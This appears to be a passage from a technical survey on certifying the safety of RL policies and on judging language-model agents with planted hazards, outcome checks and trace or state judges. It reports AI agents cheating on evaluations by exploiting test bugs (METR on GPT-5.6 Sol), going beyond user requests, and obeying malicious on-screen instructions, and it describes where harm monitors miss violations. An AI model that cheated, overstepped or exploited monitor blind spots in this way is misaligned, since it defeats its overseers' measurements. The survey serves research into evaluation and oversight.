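A 95% confidence level means that a policy above the limit has at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a policy that passed has a 95% chance of being within the limit, because that also depends on which policies a team submits. If they are all above the limit, every policy that passes is too.

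The test also often rejects policies that meet the limit. The delivery robot that goes fast only after a "dry" reading falls in 1% of episodes, which is within a 2% limit, but it fails the 149-episode test 78% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a robot would need a violation rate of about 0.07%, roughly 1/28 of the limit.

### Tests that allow some violations

A longer test can tolerate a few violations. If k of n episodes contain one, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate u at which k or fewer violations would have probability δ:

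Σ from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n episodes. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure rule. The bound is exact for every n, whereas the usual normal approximation is unreliable when violations are rare.

Ten falls in 1,000 episodes give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the fall rate at 95% confidence. A 1,000-episode test can certify the 2% limit with up to 12 falls. The robot with the 1% rate passes that test 79% of the time, instead of 22%.

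GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated the shortest tests that certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes passes the 45-episode test 9.9% of the time, as intended. If the operator responds to a failure by extending the test to 77 episodes and allowing one failure, the policy's overall chance of passing rises to 14.5%.

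Repeated attempts have the same effect. If a team submits ten policies that each fall in 2% of episodes, the chance that at least one passes the 149-episode test is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests. With ten tests, each policy needs 263 episodes without a fall instead of 149.

It matters even more that the test deliveries are independent. Suppose the floor stays wet or dry for a whole day, and one day in ten is wet. A robot that always goes fast still falls in 5% of all deliveries. If the operator runs all 149 test deliveries on one day, the robot passes whenever that day is dry, which is 90% of the time. If the floor's condition were drawn independently for each delivery, the robot would pass the 149-delivery test about once in 2,000 attempts.

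### Acceptance tests for black-box policies

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for a buyer who receives a policy as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer sends observations and gets actions back, without access to the network's weights or the training rewards.

CORE-RL records one pass-or-fail bit per episode. An episode fails if the agent misses the goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Both conditions are needed because an agent could avoid safety violations by ending every episode immediately, or finish every task while ignoring safety.

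The researchers tested policies from four learning algorithms on three simulated robot tasks. They ran 10,000 independent episodes for each policy and noise setting, with a cost budget of 100 and a 5% limit on failures. The confidence level was 90% for all nine noise settings together, so each setting needed about 98.9%. The table shows some of the results without noise. TRPO is similar to PPO and also has a Lagrangian version.

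| Task and algorithm | Missed the goal | Exceeded the budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Point Goal, PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
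| Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

Only two of the twelve policies passed the joint test. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on Car failed it, although it would have passed separate tests for the task and for safety, with upper bounds of 2.0% and 3.4%. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, so the results apply to these twelve policies and can't be used to rank the algorithms.

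A pass holds only for the conditions of the test, so passing with one kind of noise does not predict the result with another. On Point Goal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy still passed with 10% noise in its actions, at a failure rate of 3.0%, and it passed at every tested strength of the paper's "adversarial" disturbance. With 5% Gaussian noise in its sensors, its failure rate rose to 38.9%.

The budget matters just as much. The researchers trained the Lagrangian policies to keep average cost at or below 25 but judged single episodes against a budget of 100. For the Ant policy under adversarial disturbances, the average upper bound on failures was 3% at a budget of 100, 38% at 50 and 80% at 25.

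CORE-RL also bounds the average reward, but much more loosely. On Point Goal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy earned 21.7 on average, but its certified lower bound was −278. The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows in proportion to the range of possible values, which the figures imply is 20,000 here. A verdict can only be 0 or 1, so the same 10,000 episodes were enough to bound the failure rate within half a percentage point of its observed value.

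A script produced the verdicts in these tests by reading the true cost of every step. If the judge missed some violations, the operator would also need a lower bound on the catch rate.

### What access to the state adds

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled episodes to find where a policy is dangerous, which a violation rate does not show. Each episode, or "scenario", is labelled safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and the method fits two linear barrier functions to these lists, one marking a cautious safe region and the other a more generous one.

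The guarantee comes from a theorem about optimisation with sampled constraints. For N episodes, k violations and d fitted parameters, a violation rate of ε is certified if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ from i = 0 to k + d − 1 of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

With d = 1, this is the Clopper–Pearson condition. Each additional parameter weakens the bound, because a more flexible function can fit the sample by chance. A barrier with 11 parameters and no observed violations gives the same bound as ten violations would give without a barrier. For 1,000 episodes with no violations, at 95% confidence, the bound is 1.7% with 11 parameters, compared with 0.3% when d = 1.

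In return, the operator learns which states lie between the two regions. Prashant and Easwaran then train the policy further from starting points that tend to lead there. They report that, with 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.1%, this narrowed the range for the violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18% on Ant, and from 21–48% to 10–15% on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The theorem bounds violations only from above, so the upper end of each range is safer to use.

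The agents in these experiments received images, and the compressed states came from the same images. If two situations look alike but only one is dangerous, the barrier assigns them the same value. The region it marks is then a set of images that are safe on average, though some of the situations that produce them may be dangerous.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees that hold with a chosen confidence, describes another kind of certificate, introduced by Dann and colleagues. A policy certificate is an upper bound on how far the current policy's value is below the best possible value. The learner updates this bound from its data in every episode. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate falls below the operator's tolerance.

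Unlike a count of past verdicts, these certificates cover a policy that is still changing. But they bound lost reward rather than violations. If the delivery robot's reward counted only speed, always going fast would be the best policy and could get a perfect certificate even if the robot fell in 5% of episodes.

### Certifying the training data

An operator may want some assurance before any policy exists to test. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify which episodes from a fixed set of recordings an agent should imitate. Their method requires judgments about which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded its cost budget.

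A function V, trained on comparisons between clips, assigns a safety score to each state. As in earlier sections, the modeled probability of preferring clip 1 is σ(ΣV over clip 1 − ΣV over clip 2). An episode's score is the average of V over its states. Comparisons of whole clips only partly determine the scores of individual states, but averaging cancels much of the error in those scores.

A judge then labels 200 episodes drawn at random from the pool, giving one bit each. The procedure uses these labels to decide how far down the ranking the selection may go:

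1. Take the 15% of episodes with the highest scores.
2. Test the hypothesis that more than a share α of them are unsafe.
3. If the labels reject it at level δ, include more episodes and test again, down to the top 70%.
4. Stop at the first test that fails, and certify the last selection that passed.
5. If the very first test fails, refuse to issue a certificate.

The main experiments use α = 25% and δ = 10%. Suppose a selection contains N episodes, of which m have labels and k of those are unsafe. The smallest number of unsafe episodes that would break the limit is K = ⌊αN⌋ + 1. If there were exactly K, the chance of finding k or fewer among the m labelled ones would be

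Σ from i = 0 to k of C(K, i) · C(N − K, m − i) / C(N, m)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The test rejects the hypothesis if the sum is at most δ. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%. In a large pool, the selection passes the first test only if at most four of those episodes are unsafe, so a selection that is really 15% unsafe passes only about half the time.

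The tests need no Bonferroni correction because their order is fixed. The procedure can certify a bad selection only if the earliest bad selection in the series passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof does not require accurate safety scores, and poor scores lead to more refusals but not more false certificates.

The guarantee limits the chance that the procedure both issues a certificate and makes a bad selection. The chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be much higher if certificates are rare. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of repeated draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore also report an estimate of how often the procedure issues a certificate. Dividing δ by the true certification rate gives an upper bound on the share of certificates that are wrong.

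More labels help only if the pool contains a selection that is clean enough. On Point Goal, 200 labels produce a certificate about 66% of the time, and 360 would raise this to 90%. If the cleanest selection on the list exceeds α, the procedure certifies at most 10% of the time, however many labels the judge provides.

### From a certified selection to a policy

In the last stage, an agent learns to copy the actions in the selected episodes. The researchers evaluated the resulting policies on 15 simulated tasks with cost budgets of 20 or 25 and averaged the results over five training runs.

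| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safety curation | Clip comparisons and 200 labels | 12 of 15 |
| Selection by a classifier | 200 labels | 11 of 15 |
| Copying all safe episodes | A label for every episode | 12 of 15 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | A cost for every step | 5 of 15 |

The procedure issued certificates on only four of the fifteen tasks. On the other eleven, the policy learned from a cautious selection with no guarantee. Loosening α to 40% produced certificates on eight of the nine tasks analysed in detail. The classifier's result also shows that the comparisons added only one safe task. Their main benefit is that they leave all 200 labels available for the audit.

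The certificate covers the data, not the policy trained on it, and either can be safe when the other is not. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. The test also counts an episode with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe, so data can fail certification even when the resulting policy stays within its average budget. On two other tasks, copying only the truly safe episodes still produced policies that exceeded the budget, so no selection by safety label would have been enough.

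Haroon and Fleming bounded the violation rate of the policies themselves by running them and applying the Clopper–Pearson method to the new episodes, pooled across all 15 tasks. The upper bound on the share of episodes that exceeded their budget was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for a policy that copied all the data. Average cost was within budget on 12 tasks, but that is compatible with violations in a substantial share of episodes. The pooled figure is an average over tasks, so it does not bound the rate on any one of them.

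A certified selection can also help other learning methods. The Constrained Decision Transformer stayed within budget in all 36 runs when it was retrained on certified selections from the four tasks. When trained on all the data, it had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two of these tasks. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the judgments, so the study does not show how well people would supply them.

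### Why reweighting single steps fails

A learner could also copy every recorded step, rather than select whole episodes, and give safer steps more weight. Haroon and Fleming tried this with weights based on each step's exact cost. On HalfCheetah and Ant, costs reached 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. Weights based on the learned scores did better but still failed on most navigation tasks, although five of eleven settings met the budget on one version of Point Goal.

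In a small example of the problem, each of T steps offers one safe and one unsafe action, and the state shows only the step number. In 20% of the recorded episodes, an expert always acts safely. In the rest, the agent picks the safe action with probability 0.7 at each step, so 76% of all recorded actions at each step are safe.

| What the agent copies | Safe episodes, T = 20 | Safe episodes, T = 1,000 |
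|---|---|---|
| All steps equally | 0.4% | Practically none |
| All steps, with safe ones weighted 20 times as much | 73% | Practically none |
| Only the episodes without a violation | 100% | 100% |

A policy that sees only the step number cannot learn that the expert's safe actions belong together. It learns a separate probability for each step, and even a 1.6% risk per step adds up over a long episode. To keep the overall risk constant, the weight would have to grow in proportion to T. Selecting whole episodes removes all the unsafe actions if the data contain at least one safe episode.

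The proof concerns weights with an upper limit. In this example, a learner with exact costs could do just as well by deleting every unsafe step. The failure in the experiments is therefore evidence against the standard weighting method, not against every use of step costs.

### Bounding a policy from recorded transitions

When the states are accessible, recorded data can support a guarantee about the policy itself. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) assumes that the designers know which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. Only the transition probabilities are unknown.

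The method counts how often each transition occurs in the data and places an interval around each estimated probability. If a state-action pair occurs N times, the interval extends on either side by

η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N))

where δ_T is the permitted error δ divided by the number of transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities then lie within their intervals. For each state and action, a program calculates the highest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst values within the intervals. The shield removes actions for which this probability is below a threshold, and the learner improves the policy using only the remaining ones.

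Precise intervals need a lot of data. With 100 transitions and δ = 10%, a pair that occurs 1,000 times has an interval of about ±6 percentage points. Reducing this to ±1 point would take about 38,000 occurrences. A test with 149 clean episodes needs far less data, but it covers only one finished policy and requires running that policy. The shield applies to every policy the learner considers, before any of them acts.

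The shield checks whether the agent can still meet the threshold from its current state onward, but doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. An agent could take a 2% risk, survive, and then be allowed another. After ten such steps, the total risk would be about 18%, even though every action met a 98% threshold. Galesloot and colleagues accept this gap in the guarantee to keep the computation manageable.

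In experiments on four benchmarks, the shield usually prevented the learner from producing unsafe policies, and it improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. The method relies on recorded states. If the records contained only sensor readings, different states could produce the same reading, and the counts would no longer estimate the model's transition probabilities.

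### What a count of verdicts leaves open

Counting verdicts does not make training safe. Each update produces a new policy, so episodes from earlier versions do not count towards its certificate. To certify each of 100 successive policies against a 2% limit, with 95% confidence overall, an operator would need 377 episodes without a violation for each policy. Each policy would also have to act without a certificate during its own test. The final policy is also uncertified while it is being tested, and any violations counted in that test really happen, so the test belongs in a simulator or on a closed site.

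A certificate also stops being valid when the environment changes. As the previous section showed, the robot that goes fast only after a "dry" reading breaks a 2% limit once 30% of floors are wet, even if its certificate was correct when the operator issued it.

A bound on the overall rate also does not apply to each situation separately. The same robot falls in 10% of episodes with a wet floor. Testing a 2% limit for wet floors alone would take 149 such episodes without a fall, or about 1,490 deliveries in total. Someone would also have to record which floors were wet, because an operator can divide the results only by information in the trace, such as the sensor reading.

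### Goals without a deadline

Each test episode ends after a fixed number of steps, so its verdict does not cover what happens later. For requirements without a deadline, no test design can fully remove this limitation. Yang, Littman and Carbin, and separately Alur, Bansal and colleagues, proved this for linear temporal logic in papers first released in 2021. They studied learners that must find a nearly optimal policy with high confidence, using a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) summarises the results as showing that such learners exist only for requirements that can always be decided in a finite number of steps.

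A finite number of trials can miss a rare failure that is almost certain to happen over unlimited time. Suppose a robot must choose one of two corridors to patrol forever without falling. One is perfectly safe, and in the other the robot falls with probability η at each step, so it will almost certainly fall eventually. But the chance of seeing a fall in n trial steps is at most nη. Whatever n the learner uses, there is an η small enough to make the corridors look the same. A deadline of H steps removes this problem, because the wrong choice then adds at most Hη to the risk.

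Akshay and colleagues ask whether samples can at least certify an existing policy. The policy must reach a target with probability one, and the certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function that is never negative and, in every state outside the target, falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step. Because the function cannot keep falling forever, the agent must eventually reach the target. A barrier function only has to avoid rising on average, which is enough to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state but does not guarantee progress toward the target.

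They prove that no method can learn such a certificate, or check a proposed one, with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the model and the required confidence. In the simplest case, the agent waits in one state and moves to the target with probability ε per step. Until someone observes this move, the state looks exactly like a trap. Seeing the move with probability at least 1 − δ takes

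n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

samples. This is the formula from the zero-failure rule, with one difference that matters. In an acceptance test, the operator chooses ε as the risk to tolerate. Here ε is an unknown property of the environment and can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed n is enough.

Knowing a positive lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability removes the obstacle. If p_min is 1% and a transition does not occur in 299 samples from the same state and action, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that it is impossible. Without p_min, the operator could conclude only that it is rare.

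With p_min, a learner can estimate a model and calculate the expected number of steps to the target from each state. In the estimated model, this number falls by exactly one per step on average. In the real environment, it falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average, where B is its largest value and η now denotes the total error in the estimated transition probabilities. The certificate is therefore valid if η is below 1/B.

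To guarantee this in advance, the proof requires an error below (p_min/2)^D / D, where D is the largest number of steps on any state's shortest path to the target. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, that is about 10⁻¹⁴, too small to reach with any realistic amount of data. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary. The certificates remained valid in all seven of their test environments, including three where Bη was above 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee.

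The method also requires the learner to see the states and the policy to reach the target from all of them. Knowing p_min is of little use to a judge who sees only verdicts. If p_min is 0.1 and a violation requires 20 transitions of that probability in a row, the violation rate could be as low as 10⁻²⁰. Ruling out a rate that low from verdicts alone would take about 3 × 10²⁰ clean episodes.

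## Language-model agents trained and tested on outcomes

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads text or a screenshot and outputs a command or a mouse click, the computer carries it out, and the model reads the result. Developers use these agents to repair code, fill in forms and handle customer requests.

A POMDP describes this situation well. The state includes everything on the computer and the services it can reach, such as files, accounts and running processes. An observation is one screenshot or the output of one command, and most of the state never appears in either. The agent's memory is whatever the model can still read. For example, the agent trained in *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps at most the three latest screenshots, the last five turns and a short record of every earlier action. If a warning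 appeared only in an early screenshot and the record does not mention it, the agent loses it, as the delivery robot lost the depot sign in a long corridor.

Training often bases the reward only on a final check. When the agent stops, a script inspects the result, such as the formula in a spreadsheet cell, and returns a score. The script may read files that the agent never opened, but it runs only once.

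### A detector that checks every action

Kang and colleagues added a second check that covers the whole run. They started from ordinary desktop tasks, each with a script that scores the final state from 0 to 1. They planted one hazard in each of 914 tasks: a deceptive pop-up, a misleading instruction on the screen, an imitation website, login details unrelated to the task, or a note with malicious instructions. The user's goal and the final check stayed the same, and the agent could always finish without interacting with the hazard.

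After every action, a detector checks for forbidden events, such as a click inside the pop-up or text typed into the imitation website. If one occurs, the whole run counts as unsafe. Checking only the final state would miss runs in which the agent triggered the hazard and later undid its changes.

The paper defines the reward for a run as

r = r_c · r_s

where r_c is the final task score, and r_s is 1 if no forbidden event occurred at any step and 0 otherwise.

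| Run | Task score | Safety label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task safely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does half the task safely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives up without causing harm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finishes the task but triggers the hazard | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product gives an unsafe success no credit, but it scores harm no lower than harmless failure. A policy that finishes 60% of its tasks safely and triggers the hazard in the other 40% averages 0.6, while one that finishes 50% safely and gives up on the rest averages 0.5. An operator who wants to cap the violation rate would still need a separate limit.

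The safety label is also an all-success label, which can take on the order of 2^H episodes to learn from. Kang and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they use the label to select examples and never use the combined reward in reinforcement learning. They kept 460 runs on the hazard tasks in which the agent recognised the hazard and finished safely. They added 2,199 successful runs on ordinary tasks and 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or impossible to do safely, and trained the model to imitate all of them.

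Reinforcement learning came afterwards, on separate tasks without planted hazards, and rewarded only the final task score. The agent attempted each task eight times. The algorithm compared each score with the average of the eight and spread the difference evenly over the steps of that run, so useful and pointless steps got equal credit. If all eight scores were the same, it discarded those attempts. An agent that passes a pass-or-fail task 5% of the time would fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time.

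### Measured success and safety

The SCOPE models were trained from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The table shows success on OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop tasks, and "attack avoidance" on OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which an ordinary-looking instruction can lead to harm.

| Model | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| ComputerRL | 48.9% | 14.0% |
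| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| SCOPE after imitation | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| SCOPE after reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

SCOPE avoided far more attacks than any baseline, although several baselines completed more tasks. Attack avoidance was two percentage points lower when the last stage rewarded only task success, a difference of six tasks out of 300 that chance could easily explain. After all training, about 107 of the 300 tasks still ended in the harm that OS-BLIND tests for.

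The improvement in attack avoidance came mainly from the 81 refusals, not the detector. When Kang and colleagues left out the refusals, attack avoidance after imitation fell from 66.3% to 13.0%. The runs that the detector had approved mainly kept the agent useful. When the researchers replaced the safe runs on hazard tasks with more refusals, attack avoidance barely changed, at 66.7%, but OSWorld success fell from 49.7% to 43.2%.

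OS-BLIND also counts any run without the harmful result as avoidance, whether the agent continued safely, refused or failed. An agent that did nothing would score 100%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this. The 64.3% is therefore a rate of avoidance, not of safe task completion, which their combined reward measures.

### When nobody planted the hazard

The detector works because it reads the simulator's state, while the agent receives only pixels. It has access to the edges of the pop-up and the identity of the imitation website because the designers made both. The finished agent can act without this privileged information, but the same detector cannot count violations on a customer's computer, where nobody has listed the hazards.

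*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that several well-known benchmarks also check the state with access that an operator may lack, so operators cannot simply reuse those checkers in production. They have only the trace of the agent's actions, a check of the result if one exists, and any parts of the state that the customer allows someone to inspect.

Each substitute misses some violations, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the agent's errors. A checker can have high overall accuracy and still accept most errors. For example, if an agent is right in 95% of runs, a checker that accepts every run is 95% accurate but catches none of the errors.

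### Tests that reject correct work

Result checks are also sometimes wrong about the result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. The agent writes a fix without seeing the tests, and passes only if every test succeeds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged.

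| Finding | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails the tests.

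OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is still enough to distort comparisons between models that score around 80%.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. A model that has memorized the fix can supply the name the tests require, so a pass on such a problem may reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too.

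Faulty tests do more damage when they supply the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in reinforcement learning, defines two error rates: ρ⁺, the chance that a wrong response earns the reward, and ρ⁻, the chance that a right one does not. If a policy is right with probability p, its recorded success rate is

p · (1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p) · ρ⁺

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (ρ⁺) and rejects 20% of correct ones (ρ⁻), a policy that is right half the time records a 45% success rate. As long as the two error rates are the same for all responses and add up to less than 1, a better policy still records a higher success rate, so the errors slow learning but don't change which policy scores highest. The faults in SWE-bench Verified depend on the response. A test that requires a particular name rejects the same correct fixes every time, and training on it would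 teach the agent to guess names.

Both error rates depend on what counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning. Evaluators must similarly decide whether an agent that produces the required result by forbidden means has succeeded.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

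METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need, and reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

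| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The final check gives a cheating run and an honest run the same score, so someone has to look at how the agent got its result before choosing a row.

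METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as a success and raises the 11.3-hour estimate. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

An agent can also break rules without cheating on the test. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Task Completion*, call it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by violating a policy or procedure. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's request in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. A check that covers only the requested result is not designed to detect such extra actions.

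### Reply, steps and final state

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared several checks on the same 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made each of the other 300 by inserting one fault into a copy of a correct run. A fault is "loud" if the customer gets the wrong refund or a case that should be escalated isn't. It is "silent" if the outcome is still right, for example when the agent pays the correct refund without checking that the customer is eligible.

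| Check | Silent faults flagged | Loud faults flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final refund or escalation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model that reads the request and reply | 45% | 84% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check each step | 77% | 98% | 0% |
| Eight fixed rules applied to the steps | 43% | 100% | 0% |

The top row follows from the definitions, and Mohammadi measured the values in the other rows. A perfect outcome check misses every silent fault because runs with silent faults have the right outcome.

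The 45% in the next row overstates how many faults the judge can detect from the reply. Two-thirds of the faulty runs end with exactly the same reply as the correct runs they came from, so the judge cannot tell the two apart. It flags some of these faults only because it also flags many correct runs. A smaller model told to check each step flagged 99% of the faults but also all 100 correct runs, so a catch rate can be misleading on its own. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching correct runs from the catch rate.

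Access to the steps was necessary but not sufficient for catching faults. In a follow-up test, the larger model saw every step but had to judge only the reply. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the difference in flag rates between faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. Even the version that checked the steps flagged only 18% of the invented promises in the replies.

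These results are for artificial faults at one imaginary company. When a language model handled 60 cases itself, the rules and the outcome check flagged 13 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs and 4 of the other 47, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. Neither judge is clearly better on this evidence, especially since the labels could not identify two of the six fault types.

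### Inspecting the state directly

A judge can also inspect the state of the computer after the agent has finished. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that do this for 33 desktop applications and compared them with a language model that read the trace and a selection of screenshots. On 120 runs that people also judged, the programs matched the human verdict on task success in 113 cases and the language model in 95. The language model missed small differences, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

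The checking programs needed repairs before they reached that level. On 450 simple test tasks, 76 runs exposed a mistake in a checking program. An automated repair process fixed 68 of these cases, and the programs' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The comparison favours the programs because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that a program could not fully check, such as connecting the right boxes with an arrow in a drawing.

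Human verdicts contain errors too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that people had labelled successful in an existing dataset and rejected 8. The researchers also found that their automated judge agreed with people less often about how an agent had worked than about its result, which they attribute to process judgments being more subjective. This is an argument for outcome checks, because people can agree that a file is in the right folder and still disagree about whether a step was reasonable.

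The studies by Mohammadi and by Wei and colleagues concern whether agents did their work correctly. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, looked for harm, such as stolen files or damaged accounts. They used one language model to judge the same runs from different evidence. The trace judge read the agent's actions and final message. The state judge had no access to the trace but could inspect the files, browser and other parts of the environment with read-only tools. The table shows how many of the harmful runs each arrangement caught.

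| Environment | Harmful runs | Trace judge | State judge | At least one of the two | One judge with both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm desktop tasks | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

Of the 127 harmful runs, both judges caught 66, the state judge alone caught 33, the trace judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. The state judge did well on harm that changes files or settings. It missed cases in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing. It also missed a deletion, because it had no snapshot from before the run and couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that never existed.

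The choice of tasks affects which judge looks better. The file and browser tasks came from a collection built around changes to the state. OS-Harm's labellers worked from traces, which favours the trace judge on those tasks.

On the OS-Harm runs, a single judge that saw both the trace and the state investigated less than the state judge, making 12.6 tool calls on average compared with 24.1. Setia and colleagues prefer two separate verdicts, with a closer look whenever they differ. The trace also contains text written by the agent and the user. In a small experiment with six runs per wording, the wording of the task seemed to influence the trace judge even though the agent's action was the same, but the change was not statistically significant. The state judge caught the harm every time.

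### Cheap checks and thorough ones

Catching more harm meant raising more false alarms. On 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trace judge raised 6 alarms and the state judge 14, and at least one of them raised an alarm on 15. At these rates, an operator who applied both judges to 1,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, would catch about 8 of the 10 and flag about 170 harmless runs. *E-valuator* (2025) gives a statistical method for keeping a step-scoring judge's false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs it flags, below a chosen limit. The guarantee does not cover faulty runs that the judge misses.

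Thorough checks also cost more. The state judge cost about 51 cents per OS-Harm run with one language model and 4 cents with a cheaper one. SCOPE's reinforcement learning used up to 3,200 runs, so at those prices a state judge would have added between about $110 and $1,600. A script that checks a final file costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time, and anyone who doubts a verdict can read the code. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its code.

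Setia and colleagues propose using the expensive judge to improve the cheaper scripted checks. A benchmark designer would run the judge once over a broad set of tasks, see which kinds of harm the existing scripts miss, and write new scripts to catch them. These would be fast and repeatable, but would cover only the kinds of harm the judge had found.

An operator who wants a statistical certificate has to account for both false alarms and missed violations. The test for a 2% limit requires 149 clean episodes. If the state judge checked the episodes with the same error rates it had on OS-Harm, it would raise about 24 false alarms in 149 harmless episodes, so practically no agent would pass unless people reviewed every alarm. If they did and found no harm, the certified limit would be about 3.1% rather than 2%, because the judge catches only 64% of violations. Even that limit would hold only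 if the judge caught at least 64% of the new agent's violations, and Setia and colleagues measured the rate on one agent in one set of tasks.
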